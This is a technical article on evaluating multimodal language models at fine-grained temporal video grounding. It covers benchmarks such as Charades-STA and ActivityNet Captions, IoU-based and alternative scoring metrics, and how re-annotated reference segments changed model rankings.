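# Evaluating multimodal language models on fine-grained temporal video grounding

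## What temporal video grounding asks of a model

Temporal video grounding is the task of finding when a described event happens in a video. It is also called video moment retrieval or temporal sentence grounding. A model receives a video and a short description, the query, and must return the event's start and end times. *A Survey on Video Temporal Grounding with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example query "person tidy up the floor", whose answer is 34.6 to 54.0 seconds. The videos are untrimmed, meaning they also contain footage unrelated to the query, and much of the difficulty is in telling the relevant part from the rest. This ability is useful for searching surveillance recordings and editing raw footage.

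In the notation of *TimeLens* (2025), a model takes a video *v* and a query *q* and returns a segment *S* = (*t*_start, *t*_end). Both times must lie between 0 and *T*, the video's length in seconds. Human annotators mark the start and end of a reference segment beforehand. The score depends on how much the two segments overlap, usually measured by temporal intersection over union (IoU), which is the time they share divided by the time that either of them covers.

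The definition assumes that the event happens, and that it happens only once. *TimeLens* lists both as conditions for a valid test item. Ordinary footage often doesn't meet them, because people open the same door several times and a user may search for something that never happened.

### Knowing what without knowing when

Video question answering is the more familiar test of video understanding, but a model can do well on it without locating the relevant moment. Another of Wu and colleagues' examples asks why a boy in green bent down on a sofa. The answer is that he wanted a closer look at a baby, and the evidence appears between 24.5 and 27.9 seconds. A plain question-answering test gives full marks for this answer without checking whether the model relied on those 3.4 seconds, another shot of the two children, or a sensible guess about why people bend over sofas.

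*VideoZeroBench* (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models answer a question about a video correctly but fail to locate the evidence in time. It has 500 hard questions about 138 videos, which last 11 minutes on average, and marks the time of the evidence for 442 of the questions. Each model first answered the question, then in a separate prompt gave the time intervals that support the answer. The intervals counted as correct if their IoU with the reference was above 0.3, a lenient threshold. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 24.8% of the questions correctly, but only 14.2% with a correct time as well. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 18.8% to 6.4%. The open model Qwen3.5-397B answered 53 questions (10.6%) correctly, but none with a correct time.

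Part of each drop, probably a small part, comes from counting the 58 questions without a marked time as failures at the stricter level. People who took a 50-question sample under the same rule dropped only from 67.6% to 63.5%. The models also received different input. Gemini got whole videos with sound, while GPT-5.6 Sol got at most 96 still frames of each. The figures therefore rank the systems as people can use them today, but they don't show how well each model would do with the same input.

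### From frames to a written time

All of these systems are multimodal language models, which are text generators with an added component that takes in images. In the usual design, as Wu and colleagues describe it, software first picks still frames *V* from the video. A vision encoder *E*, which is a neural network for images, turns each frame into a set of numerical vectors known as visual tokens, giving the features *F* = *E*(*V*). An adapter *Q* then converts these into the format that the language model uses for words, *X*_v = *Q*(*F*). The query and the instructions become text tokens *X*_t. The language model receives the visual and text tokens as one sequence, [*X*_v, *X*_t], and continues it with text.

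Gemini samples one frame per second by default, and Google's developer guide, *Video understanding*, gives 258 tokens per frame, or 66 at low resolution. At 258 tokens per frame, a 30-second clip becomes 30 frames and 7,740 visual tokens, while a query such as "person turn a light on" is only five words. A 6.7-minute cooking video becomes about 104,000 tokens. Tokens cost money and fill the model's limited input, so testers rarely use anything close to the 25 or 30 frames per second of ordinary video.

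An image doesn't show when it occurs in a video, so the system has to supply the timing. Gemini's software adds a timestamp for every second of video. For GPT models, the *TimeLens* team put a text label such as "Frame at 2.5s:" before each image. Without timing information, a model could at best count frames. Wu and colleagues attribute much of standard models' weakness to vision encoders that treat a video as an unordered collection of pictures.

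The model writes its answer as ordinary text, generating the times in the same way as the rest of its reply. The prompt for the TimeLens models asks for a sentence giving the event's start and end in seconds, and a script then extracts the two numbers. An error can occur at any step. The event may fall between two sampled frames. Even if the frames show it, the model may pick another part of the video, fail to recognise the event, or recognise it and write down the wrong time.

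Products also differ in how they take in video. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists images as an accepted input for the model and video as unsupported, so anyone who tests it on video must choose the frames, and that choice affects the score. The *TimeLens* team tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through a service that allowed 50 images per request, and for videos longer than 80 seconds they tiled four frames into each image. Gemini accepts the video file itself and by default uses a fixed sample of frames. Since September 2026, some of its Flash models have also had a mode in which the model repeatedly requests the stretches it needs, at a frame rate it chooses (Doshi and Lučić, 2026, *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*).

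### The models under comparison

Video-ChatGPT (2023) was among the first models that could hold a conversation about a video, along with VideoChat and VideoLLaMA, which appeared at about the same time. They could describe a clip but were close to useless for locating events in time. Song (2024), in *Temporal Grounding of Activities using Multimodal Large Language Models*, lists their results on Charades-STA, a standard test set of household videos. Video-ChatGPT reached an IoU of 0.5 on 7.7% of the queries, and the other two did so on less than 4%. Song also tested a two-step method on a sample of 128 queries, in which GPT-4 Vision described the frames one at a time and GPT-4 named the interval from those descriptions alone. This succeeded on 18.0% of the queries, against 16.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro working directly from the video, a difference of only two queries.

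These figures are out of date, because the commercial GPT and Gemini models have since gone through several generations, from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2026 releases such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These are general-purpose models, and grounding is only one of their many abilities. Outsiders can vary the prompt and the video frames they give a model, but they cannot inspect its internals.

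Researchers can do more with open general models, because they can download them, retrain them and read their internal probabilities. Grounding papers most often use Alibaba's Qwen models, specifically Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. Alibaba (2026) followed these in February with Qwen3.5, which handles several media natively. Newer general models are not always better at timing. In Meng and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-397B answered slightly more questions correctly than Qwen3-VL-235B (10.6% against 9.6%), but its intervals had a mean IoU of 3.1%, against 19.6% for the older model. Qwen3.5 was limited to 250 frames, against 384 for Qwen3-VL, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

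The last group is models trained specifically for grounding. TimeChat and VTimeLLM were trained on large collections of videos annotated with timestamps. Time-R1 and the TimeLens models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model according to the IoU between the segment it proposes and the reference. Most of these models start from an open general-purpose model. TimeLens-7B, for instance, starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so comparing the two shows what the extra training adds.

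Some models classed as general may already have been trained for grounding. The *TimeLens* team saw no gain when they applied their reinforcement recipe directly to Qwen3-VL, and they suspect that Alibaba had already trained the model on grounding data in much the same way. Huang, Devereux and Wang (2026), in *Your VLM Already Knows When*, likewise describe Qwen2.5-VL's own grounding pipeline as benefiting from such data. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can check whether this is also true of GPT or Gemini.

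"Zero-shot" means that a model did not train on the dataset that supplies the test, though it may have trained for grounding on other data. In Huang and colleagues' tables, TimeMarker counts as zero-shot on Charades-STA even though it trained on more than a million grounding examples from other sources. They use "training-free" for methods that use no time labels at any stage, and "fully supervised" for systems that learned from the test dataset's own training videos. On the cooking videos of TACoS, the fully supervised specialist UniVTG reached an IoU of 0.5 on 35.0% of queries, while VTimeLLM, which had trained for grounding on other footage, did so on 3.9%. Much of a model's apparent skill at grounding can come from familiarity with one kind of video and its annotators' habits.

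### The standard test sets

Four datasets account for most published scores.

| Test set | Footage | Mean video length | Mean event length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charades-STA | Everyday activities indoors | 31 s | 8 s |
| ActivityNet Captions | Many kinds of human activity, from YouTube | 118 s | 37 s |
| QVHighlights | YouTube vlogs and news | 150 s | 25 s |
| TACoS | Cooking | 4.8 or 6.7 min | – |

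Charades-STA has 16,128 queries, 3,720 of them in the test set, and most are plain phrases of about seven words. ActivityNet Captions uses longer descriptions of about 15 words each. In QVHighlights, every video is cut to 150 seconds and a query can have several separate answers, as about a third of the validation queries do. TACoS has only 127 videos, all of people cooking, so the steps look much alike. Many of the reference segments in the first three datasets are wrong, and the errors are serious enough to change which models rank highest.

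Published average video lengths sometimes disagree. For ActivityNet Captions, Huang and colleagues give a mean of 180 seconds in one place and 125 in another. The table uses the 117.6 seconds reported in *A Paradigm Shift* (2026) because it is close to the *TimeLens* figure of 118.1 for the test videos. For TACoS, *GIRL-DETR* (2026) reports 4.79 minutes over the whole dataset, while Huang and colleagues report 6.7 minutes for the test samples. The gap might come from longer videos in the test portion, or from averaging over queries, which would count a video once for each of its queries.

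Event lengths matter more for fine-grained timing. The average event fills about a quarter of a Charades-STA video, almost a third of an ActivityNet video and a sixth of a QVHighlights clip. Averages can obscure short events, and Huang and colleagues found that 38% of ActivityNet queries concern events of less than 15 seconds, but even 15 seconds is a long time for a single action. A model can therefore score well on these datasets and still be poor at locating events that last only a moment.

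### Brief events and subtle behaviour

A brief event lasts about two seconds or less. When someone turns on a light, for example, a hand goes to the switch and the room brightens. At one frame per second, a model may receive one frame of the dark room and one of the bright room, with none showing the hand. It could still infer roughly when the light came on, but it would have little basis for deciding when the action began.

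A subtle behaviour is an action of any length that only small visual changes distinguish from its surroundings or from similar actions. Putting on a shoe can take ten seconds, which gives a model plenty of frames, but a single frame of someone bent over with a hand at the shoe looks much the same when the shoe is coming off. A model can tell the two actions apart only by the order of the frames.

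In one such case, Song used the open model LLaVA 7B to describe a frame from the middle of the action for the query "person put on shoes". Its description was of a person holding trousers, "likely in the process of putting on or taking off the pants". After extra training on descriptions written by GPT-4 Vision, the model correctly described the person as putting on shoes, though the same frame would have fit taking them off nearly as well.

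## How timestamp accuracy is scored

Almost every published score for this task starts from IoU, the overlap between the predicted segment and the reference segment. If the prediction runs from *p*₁ to *p*₂ and the reference from *r*₁ to *r*₂, then

shared = max(0, min(*p*₂, *r*₂) − max(*p*₁, *r*₁))

IoU = shared / [(*p*₂ − *p*₁) + (*r*₂ − *r*₁) − shared]

The denominator is the sum of the two lengths minus the shared time, which the sum counts twice. Scores range from 0 for an answer that does not overlap the reference to 1 for an exact match.

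An example comes from *Supplementary Materials for V-STaR*, the appendix to a benchmark that tests whether video models can identify what happens, when and where. In a television scene, two people walk up a flight of stairs from 5.27 to 20.78 seconds. One model answered 6.97 to 22.89 seconds. The two segments share 13.81 seconds and together cover 17.62, so the IoU is 0.78. Another model answered 15.4 to 26.7 seconds, and the appendix prints an IoU of 0.52 for it. The formula gives 0.25, so two digits were probably swapped. The printed score would pass a threshold of 0.5, but the correct one would not.

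### From one answer to a benchmark score

Testers combine the IoUs of all *N* queries in two ways:

R1@*m* = (number of queries with IoU ≥ *m*) / *N*

mIoU = (sum of all IoUs) / *N*

The 1 in R1 means that only the top answer counts. Under the general form, R@*n*, a query counts as correct if any of the first *n* answers overlaps enough. This suits systems that return a ranked list, but a language model normally writes one answer.

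Papers usually report R1 at IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The staircase answer has an IoU of 0.78, so it is a hit at all three. Suppose the same model scores 0.62, 0.45 and 0 on three more queries. Over the four queries, its R1@0.3 is 75%, R1@0.5 is 50% and R1@0.7 is 25%. Its mIoU is (0.78 + 0.62 + 0.45 + 0) / 4, or 46%.

mIoU equals the average of R1@*m* over all thresholds from 0 to 1, because an answer with an IoU of 0.78 is a hit at every threshold up to 0.78 and a miss above it. Models with the same mIoU can therefore differ in how often they are roughly right and how often they are precise. On the corrected version of Charades-STA from *TimeLens*, the open models VideoChat-Flash-7B and MiMo-VL-7B have nearly the same mIoU, 39.7% and 39.6%. VideoChat-Flash more often finds roughly the right interval (60.2% against 57.9% at R1@0.3), while MiMo-VL more often matches it closely (42.6%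 against 37.9% at R1@0.5).

### Why the same error costs a brief event more

Take an event of length *g* and an answer of exactly the right length that starts *d* seconds late. The two segments share *g* − *d* seconds and together cover *g* + *d*, so

IoU = (*g* − *d*) / (*g* + *d*), or 0 if *d* is *g* or more.

If a predicted segment has the same length *g* as the event, it can be shifted by at most *g*(1 − *m*)/(1 + *m*) and still count as a hit at IoU threshold *m*. At R1@0.5, that is a third of the event's length.

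| Event length | IoU after a 0.5 s shift | Largest shift at R1@0.3 | Largest shift at R1@0.5 | Largest shift at R1@0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.33 | 0.54 s | 0.33 s | 0.18 s |
| 2 s | 0.60 | 1.1 s | 0.67 s | 0.35 s |
| 8 s | 0.88 | 4.3 s | 2.7 s | 1.4 s |
| 20 s | 0.95 | 10.8 s | 6.7 s | 3.5 s |
| 37 s | 0.97 | 19.9 s | 12.3 s | 6.5 s |

Events last eight seconds on average in Charades-STA and 37 seconds in ActivityNet Captions. A model can be twelve seconds late on an average ActivityNet event and still count as correct at R1@0.5. For a one-second event, R1@0.7 allows an error of about four frames of ordinary video.

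Rounding alone can make a prediction fail when the event is short. If an event runs from 10.4 to 11.4 seconds and the model answers "10 to 11", the intersection over union (IoU) is 0.43, which is below the 0.5 threshold. If the event lasts eight seconds, from 10.4 to 18.4, and the model answers "10 to 18", the IoU is 0.90.

IoU suits someone who wants to cut the event out of the footage, since a clip that is half a second off loses half of a one-second event. It's a poor measure for someone who only wants to jump to the right place and press play. A model with the same timing error in seconds everywhere will also score lower on a test set with shorter events, so a fall in mIoU from one dataset to another doesn't by itself show that the model's timing got worse.

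Errors in length follow a similar rule. For an event lasting *g* seconds, an answer with the right centre but *w* extra seconds on each side scores *g*/(*g* + 2*w*). Half a second of padding on each side lowers the score to 0.5 for a one-second event, but only to 0.89 for an eight-second event.

Padding can also raise a score when annotators marked events generously. In *Towards Agentic Video Corpus Moment Retrieval*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a search step to pick a video from a large collection, then had GPT-6 Luna write the times. On Charades-FIG, which keeps the videos and reference segments of Charades-STA but has more detailed queries, the system found the right video and reached an IoU of 0.5 for 11.75% of queries. Widening every answer by two seconds on each side, a margin chosen using 20 labelled training queries, raised this to 21.37%, although the model was no better at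 finding events. The search step picked the right video for 32.77% of queries either way, so the hit rate within those videos rose from about 36% to 65%.

The effect of adding two seconds to each side of an answer depends on the annotators' habits. On DiDeMo-FIG, it raised the score from 14.88% to 32.44%. DiDeMo's annotators marked time in five-second units, so an answer shorter than 2.5 seconds can't reach an IoU of 0.5, however accurate it is. On ActivityNet-FIG, where events average 40 seconds, the score rose only from 22.39% to 24.91%. Xu and colleagues also found that people who marked the events afresh chose shorter segments than the original annotators. R1@0.5 on these datasets therefore partly measures agreement with one group's idea of how much lead-in to include. The same margin would greatly lower scores on brief events, since a perfect answer to a one-second event would have an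 IoU of only 0.2 after widening.

### Scores earned without finding the event

The simplest answer a model can give without locating the event is the whole video. This always contains the event, so its IoU is the event's length divided by the video's length, *g*/*T*. For an 8-second event in a 31-second video, the IoU is 0.26.

Answering every query with the whole video can score competitively on datasets with long events. *A Closer Look at Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos* (Yuan et al., 2021) reports that in ActivityNet Captions, about 40% of queries concern an event that takes up more than 30% of the video, 20% one that takes up more than half, and 10% one that takes up more than 70%. The whole-video answer therefore scores roughly 40% at R1@0.3, 20% at R1@0.5 and 10% at R1@0.7. In the paper's tests, this baseline reached 11.9% at R1@0.7 and matched leading trained systems of the time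 at R1@0.3. On the paper's version of Charades-STA, it scored zero at R1@0.7 because no event fills half of its video.

The whole-video answer earns an mIoU equal to the average of *g*/*T*, the share of the video that the event fills, which is 19.29% in V-STaR. On the benchmark's videos of up to a minute, GPT-4o's mIoU was 19.2%, Gemini 2 Flash's was 22.7% and Qwen2.5-VL's was 13.3%. Events probably fill a larger share of these short videos than of the benchmark as a whole, so the whole-video answer would do at least as well on them as GPT-4o. V-STaR excludes any event that fills more than half of its video, which keeps the whole-video answer from passing the higher IoU thresholds.

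Models sometimes give the entire video as their answer. The open model InternVL2-8B mostly did this when Huang and colleagues asked it for start and end times on Charades-STA. Its R1@0.3 was 32.1%, which looks like modest skill, but its R1@0.5 was 3.8%.

A fixed-width answer is less obviously empty. Suppose a system always returns a segment of *W* seconds. Even if it centres that segment perfectly on the event, the IoU can't exceed

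min(*W*, *g*) / max(*W*, *g*),

because the shorter of the two lies inside the longer. At a threshold of 0.5 only events between *W*/2 and 2*W* can count. An 8-second window can succeed on events of 4 to 16 seconds, which suits Charades-STA, and a system can do well there without ever detecting where an event starts or ends.

Huang and colleagues tested this ceiling with their clip-scanning method, which finds a likely position and puts a fixed window around it. With an 80-second window on ActivityNet Captions, only events of 40 to 160 seconds can pass R1@0.5, unless the end of the video cuts the window short. Those exceptions account for the 3% to 24% hit rates on shorter events. For the query "powdered sugar is sprinkled over the cake", the method chose a position inside the 8.5-second event, but its answer scored 0.14. For events of 45 to 110 seconds, the position was good enough to allow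 a hit on 92 to 95% of queries, but only 50 to 56% scored one. These low scores reflect the fixed window, but a reader who sees only R1@0.5 would conclude that the model had failed to recognise the event.

A model can also guess well from where events tend to fall in a video. Otani, Nakashima and colleagues (2020) found in *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval* that random segments reach R1@0.5 on 10.8% of Charades-STA queries and 13.6% of ActivityNet queries. A baseline that used only the first verb of the query, and no video, did much better and beat several trained systems, since "open" events in Charades tend to come at the start of the video and "leave" events at the end. When they cut the videos into short pieces and shuffled the pieces, 2D-TAN, a leading specialised model of the time, gave exactly the same answer as before for 67.9% of ActivityNet queries.

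Yuan and colleagues responded by rearranging the datasets so that events fall at different positions in the test videos than in the training videos. On their ActivityNet version, a method that guessed from the usual positions scored 13.6% at R1@0.7 on familiar positions and 0.1% on the rearranged ones. A general model that has never trained on a dataset can't have learned where its events usually fall, so it has less to gain from this kind of guessing.

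### Different errors with the same overlap

Very different mistakes can get the same IoU. For an event from 10 to 20 seconds, the answers 10 to 15, 10 to 30 and 5 to 25 all score 0.5. The first misses half of the event, while the other two include all of it but add ten seconds outside it.

Yuan and colleagues proposed discounted recall to separate such answers. It keeps the hit-or-miss test of R1@*m* but multiplies each hit by two factors, one for each end of the segment:

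dR1@*m* = (1/*N*) × Σ hit × (1 − |*p*₁ − *r*₁|/*T*) × (1 − |*p*₂ − *r*₂|/*T*)

In a 60-second video, the answer 10 to 15 gets 1 × (1 − 5/60) = 0.92 and the answer 10 to 30 gets 0.83. *Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos* (2022), a survey, illustrates the measure with a similar pair of answers that have equal IoU, and describes its purpose as restraining overlong predictions. The discount is largest for the whole-video answer. If an event fills the first 35% of a video, answering with the whole video gets full credit under R1@0.3 but a discounted credit of 0.35. On the part of Yuan and colleagues' ActivityNet data that resembles the original, the whole-video baseline scored 29.6% on discounted recall at 0.3, compared with 49.2% for 2D-TAN.

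Discounted recall measures how often a model's answer overlaps the event enough to count, and reduces the credit for each such answer by how far off its boundaries are relative to the length of the video. In a long video, this discount almost disappears. For an event from 10 to 20 seconds in a one-hour video, the answers 10 to 15 and 10 to 30 score 0.999 and 0.997. An answer that narrowly misses the event still scores zero.

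### Errors in seconds

The most direct alternative is the mean absolute error, which averages the distance in seconds between predicted and true boundaries:

error = (|*p*₁ − *r*₁| + |*p*₂ − *r*₂|) / 2

Boundary error in seconds measures how far off the model's timestamps typically are. A half-second shift adds 0.5 seconds of error whether the event lasts one second or sixty, so brief events aren't penalized more than long ones. The metric isn't standard in this field, and Wu and colleagues name only mIoU and R@*n* as the key measures for finding a described moment.

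A single very wrong answer can distort the mean error. If 99 answers are each half a second off and one is 3,000 seconds off, the mean error is about 30 seconds, though no answer is off by close to that amount. The median, 0.5 seconds, is more informative. A refusal also has no error in seconds, so the tester has to drop it or invent a penalty.

Tolerance accuracy avoids both problems by measuring the share of answers within a fixed distance δ of the true moment, where δ is how close an answer must be for a stated purpose. It's the natural measure for instants, such as the frame in which a hand first touches a cup, because an instant has no length and so its IoU with any prediction is zero.

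A tolerance accuracy score is hard to interpret without the tolerance and the video's length. A tolerance of five frames is 0.2 seconds in a video that runs at 25 frames per second, but five seconds if the frames are sampled once per second. The video's length matters because a random guess lands within δ of the target with a probability of about 2δ/*T* in a video of length *T*. With a tolerance of one second, that is 7% in a 30-second clip and 0.3% in a ten-minute video. When the predicted segment has the right length, R1@0.5 is also a kind of tolerance test, but its tolerance is a third of the event's length, while tolerance accuracy uses the same tolerance for every event.

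### Queries with several segments

Some queries describe something that happens more than once, and then both the reference and the answer may contain several segments. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TimeLens2*, a family of grounding models that can return any number of segments, extend IoU by joining the segments on each side first:

set IoU = (time in both joined sets) / (time in either joined set)

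When the prediction and the ground truth each have one segment, this is ordinary IoU. It measures the share of relevant seconds the model found, with a penalty for including irrelevant ones.

F1 counts events instead of seconds. Wu and colleagues list it for dense captioning, a related task in which a model describes and times every event in a video. A predicted segment counts as correct if it overlaps enough with a reference segment that no other prediction has already matched. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, recall is the share of reference segments that some prediction matched, and

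F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Set IoU and F1 can disagree sharply when events differ in length. If the queried action happens from 10 to 12 seconds and again from 40 to 60, a model that finds only the long event gets a set IoU of 20/22, or 0.91, and one that finds only the brief event gets 2/22, or 0.09. Both get an F1 of 0.67, with perfect precision and a recall of one half. A high set IoU on footage with both long and brief events is therefore weak evidence that a model finds the brief ones.

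F1 depends on how the model divides up its answer. If a model returns 10 to 12 correctly and then reports the long event as three consecutive pieces (40 to 47, 47 to 54 and 54 to 60), it has marked exactly the right seconds and its set IoU is 1. But at a threshold of 0.5, none of the three pieces matches the long event, and F1 falls to 0.33. Zhu and colleagues criticize MUSEG, an earlier training method that pairs predicted and reference segments one to one, for the same reason. In their example, two answers that cover identical stretches of time score 1.0 and 0.32 under this pairing rule because one splits the time differently.

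Tests of question answering with evidence sometimes use intersection over prediction (IoP), which divides the overlap between the predicted and correct intervals by the length of the prediction alone. It measures how much of the predicted clip is relevant. A tenth of a second taken from the middle of a 20-second event gets a perfect score, so a high IoP doesn't show that the model found the event's boundaries.

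### How far away is a miss?

IoU is zero whenever an answer doesn't overlap the reference, whether it misses by one second or one hour. Zhu and colleagues examined 4,332 answers that scored zero from a version of their model trained on IoU alone, about a quarter of its answers across seven test sets. In 644 cases, the gap between answer and event was no longer than the event itself. In 808 it was between one and five times as long, and in the other 2,880 it was more than five times as long. Many of the 644 look like boundary errors on short events, while most of the 2,880 are probably search errors, and the two kinds of error have quite different remedies.

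Their solution is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the predicted time to turn it into the true time. First, spread one unit of weight evenly over the reference and one unit evenly over the prediction. Then, for each moment *t*, let *F*(*t*) be the share of the weight that lies before *t*. The distance is the area between the two curves:

*W*₁ = ∫ |*F*_prediction(*t*) − *F*_reference(*t*)| d*t*

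If an event runs from 10 to 12 seconds and the model answers 13 to 15, the area between the reference and prediction curves gives a distance of 3 seconds, the same as the shift. The reference curve rises from 0 to 1 between seconds 10 and 12 while the prediction curve stays at 0, which gives an area of 1. The curves are then 1 apart until second 13, which adds 1. The prediction curve rises to 1 between seconds 13 and 15, which adds another 1. If the model answers 60 to 62, the distance is 50 seconds.

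Zhu and colleagues turn this distance into a training reward between 0 and 1, exp(−*W*₁/length), where length is the duration of the reference event. If they divided by the duration of the model's answer instead, the model could increase its reward by giving very long answers. The reward is exp(−1.5), or 0.22, for the answer 13 to 15 and exp(−25), or nearly 0, for the answer 60 to 62.

The measures can be set side by side for this event in a 100-second video:

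| Answer | IoU | Mean error | Both ends within 1 s | *W*₁ | Wasserstein reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 s | 1.00 | 0 s | yes | 0 s | 1.00 |
| 9–13 s | 0.50 | 1 s | yes | 0.5 s | 0.78 |
| 11–13 s | 0.33 | 1 s | yes | 1 s | 0.61 |
| 13–15 s | 0 | 3 s | no | 3 s | 0.22 |
| 60–62 s | 0 | 50 s | no | 50 s | about 0 |
| Whole video | 0.02 | 49 s | no | 40 s | about 0 |

For two segments of equal length, the Wasserstein distance is the shift in seconds, so it gives no information beyond the mean error. It is more useful with several segments, where there may be no obvious way to pair predicted boundaries with true ones, because it needs no pairing and doesn't change when a model splits one stretch of time into pieces.

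The Wasserstein reward helps most in reinforcement learning, where the model gives several answers to the same query and learns from which scored better. If no answer overlaps the correct segment, all of them get an IoU of zero and the model can't learn from comparing them. Adding the Wasserstein reward gave the answers different scores in 75.8% of the groups where this happened.

But for brief events, the reward drops quickly with distance. An answer five event-lengths away earns less than 0.01, and for a two-second event that is only ten seconds. Zhu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Adding the reward in training produced some overlap in 21.9% of the nearest misses but only 5.7% of the farthest. The distance in seconds keeps increasing as answers get further away, so it is a better measure of how far off a model is.

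### Conventions that move results

Papers that use the same formula can still score the same answers differently. For example, Wu and colleagues count an IoU of exactly 0.5 as passing R1@0.5, while *TimeLens* requires the IoU to exceed 0.5. This rarely matters with decimal timestamps, but ties are common with whole seconds and short events. For an event from 10 to 12 seconds, the answers 10 to 11, 11 to 12, 10 to 14 and 9 to 13 all score exactly 0.5.

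The way a benchmark scores answers without a readable time can change results substantially. Huang and colleagues score them as zero. In their comparison of prompts on 400 Charades-STA queries, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept to the requested format 95.5% of the time and reached an R1@0.5 of 37.0% when the prompt stated the video's length. When they added a timestamp for every frame, it kept to the format only 66.8% of the time and scored 18.5%. If they had dropped the badly formatted answers instead, and none of those could be read, the scores would have been about 38.7% and 27.7%, and the gap would have shrunk from 18.5 points to about 11. A third prompt, which asked the model to reason before answering, produced no readable times, so it scores zero under their rule and would have no score if unreadable answers were dropped.

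Scoring an answer with no readable time as zero is better for judging a product, because a user who gets no time has gained nothing. Dropping such answers gives a fairer idea of what the model perceived, provided the evaluators also report how many they dropped. V-STaR does both. Its appendix shows refusals such as "I'm unable to" with an IoU of 0.00, but its results table has a dash where a model never produced a formatted answer for a task. In training, Zhu and colleagues subtract a full point for an unreadable answer, so it scores lower than any readable wrong answer.

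Missing test items raise the same problem. Otani and colleagues found that the published evaluation of SCDM, another specialised model, had left out some test samples, so they had to recompute its score before comparing it with others. YouTube videos also disappear over time. Huang and colleagues could still obtain the videos for only 1,441 of the 1,550 QVHighlights queries, and their method reached an R1@0.5 of 43.0% on those. Counting the lost queries as failures would lower the score to 40.0%, which would be unfair to the method. However, results from two papers that test on different surviving videos aren't strictly comparable.

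Scoring rules differ most on queries with more than one acceptable answer. For QVHighlights, Huang and colleagues follow the common practice of comparing the prediction with each reference segment and keeping the best IoU. If the queried event happens from 10 to 20 seconds and from 100 to 120, a model that returns only the first segment gets 1.0 under this rule. It gets 0.33 under set IoU, which compares the prediction with all the reference segments together and so penalizes the missed one.

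A query may also have several answers because people disagree about it. Otani and colleagues had five new annotators mark a segment for each of 1,000 Charades-STA and 1,288 ActivityNet queries. They then calculated R1@0.5 separately against the dataset's original segment, the new segment closest to the answer being scored, and the most typical new segment, the one with the highest average IoU with the other four. "Person" in the table is an annotator picked at random for each query.

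| Compared with | Charades-STA: person | Charades-STA: SCDM | ActivityNet: person | ActivityNet: 2D-TAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original segment | 42.8% | 51.7% | 35.4% | 44.8% |
| Closest of five | 83.3% | 59.5% | 72.4% | 60.2% |
| Most typical of five | 66.8% | 34.5% | 52.3% | 36.6% |

Both models score higher than people against the original segments, probably because they learned the original annotators' habits from the training data. 2D-TAN is unlikely to be better than people at the task, since it often ignored the order of the video. Against five new annotations, people score much higher than both models, whether predictions are compared with the most typical segment or the closest one. However, using the closest segment raises all scores, even for guesses. On Charades-STA, a baseline that saw only the query's verb scored 18.7% against the most typical segment and 36.5% against the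 closest.

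## How accurately models localise events on the main benchmarks

A grounding score measures agreement with segments that people marked, so an error in a reference segment can make a correct answer count as a miss. In December 2025, *TimeLens* rechecked the test queries of Charades-STA, ActivityNet Captions and QVHighlights and re-annotated the events. On Charades-STA, the corrections changed some models' scores by 30 points or more and nearly reversed the ranking. Most earlier comparisons between general and specialised models use the uncorrected versions.

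### What was wrong with the reference segments

The team first defined what makes a test item valid. The query must be clear enough to pick out one event, which "the game continues" isn't, and that event must appear in the video. Each query for a given video must describe a different event, because near-duplicates give one event extra weight in the average. The wording must not reveal the event's position, as "ending credits" does, since a model could then place the event without watching the video. The segment should cover the whole event and nothing else, and no other part of the video should fit the query.

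Annotators found these conditions too abstract to apply directly, so the team turned them into a short form. An annotator watched the whole video on mute, without seeing the original times, and had all of its queries side by side to make duplicates easier to spot. For each query, the annotator recorded whether the event happened once, several times, never or "impossible to tell", and whether another query had already described the same event.

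If the query was sound, the annotator tidied its wording and marked the start and end of the event. Otherwise, the annotator rewrote the query until it fitted exactly one event. For example, "a person walking" could become "a person walking while holding an ice cream". If no rewording worked, the annotator chose a new event to describe. The same person found and fixed each fault, partly for speed and partly because people are less likely to repeat a mistake they have just diagnosed. A second annotator then checked every item, and the team rejected any batch with too many errors.

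In Charades-STA, 20.6% of the queries broke the rule against duplicates and 34.9% had inaccurate times, though these groups may overlap. The other two test sets also had high error rates, but with a different mix of faults. Across the three corrected sets, 6,463 of the 9,404 queries (69%) have new or revised wording, and the other 2,941 kept their wording but got new times. The team removed 357 of the 3,720 Charades-STA queries. For ActivityNet, the team corrected only a sample of 4,500 queries, spread evenly over video lengths, so the videos average 135 seconds, up from 118 in the original.

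Annotators made the corrected references by reading the time off the video player and typing it in as minutes and seconds, apparently without fractions. An event that runs from 10.5 to 11.5 seconds may therefore appear as 10 to 12. A perfect answer would then have an IoU of 0.5 and fail at the 0.5 threshold, because the team requires the IoU to exceed the threshold. For an eight-second event, the same rounding lowers the IoU by at most about a tenth. The team also gives no figure for how closely its annotators agree, so nobody knows what score a careful person would get. Otani and colleagues' five annotators disagreed often enough on the original queries that a score of 100% is surely impossible, even with better wording.

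### How the corrections reordered the models

The table shows nine models' scores on Charades-STA, in percent, before and after the corrections. An asterisk marks a score from the model's own paper. The *TimeLens* team measured all the others.

| Model | R1@0.5, original | R1@0.5, corrected | mIoU, original | mIoU, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.5 | 61.1 | 34.6 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.8 | 56.1 | 31.1 | 48.6 |
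| TimeLens-7B | 39.8 | 55.6 | 42.3 | 48.8 |
| GPT-4o | 27.9 | 44.5 | 34.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5 | 18.3 | 42.0 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| VideoChat-Flash-7B | 51.4* | 37.9 | 45.2* | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.2 | 37.8 | 43.6* | 39.3 |
| Time-R1-7B | 60.8* | 32.0 | 58.1* | 36.6 |
| VideoChat-R1-7B | 71.7* | 30.8 | 60.8* | 33.7 |

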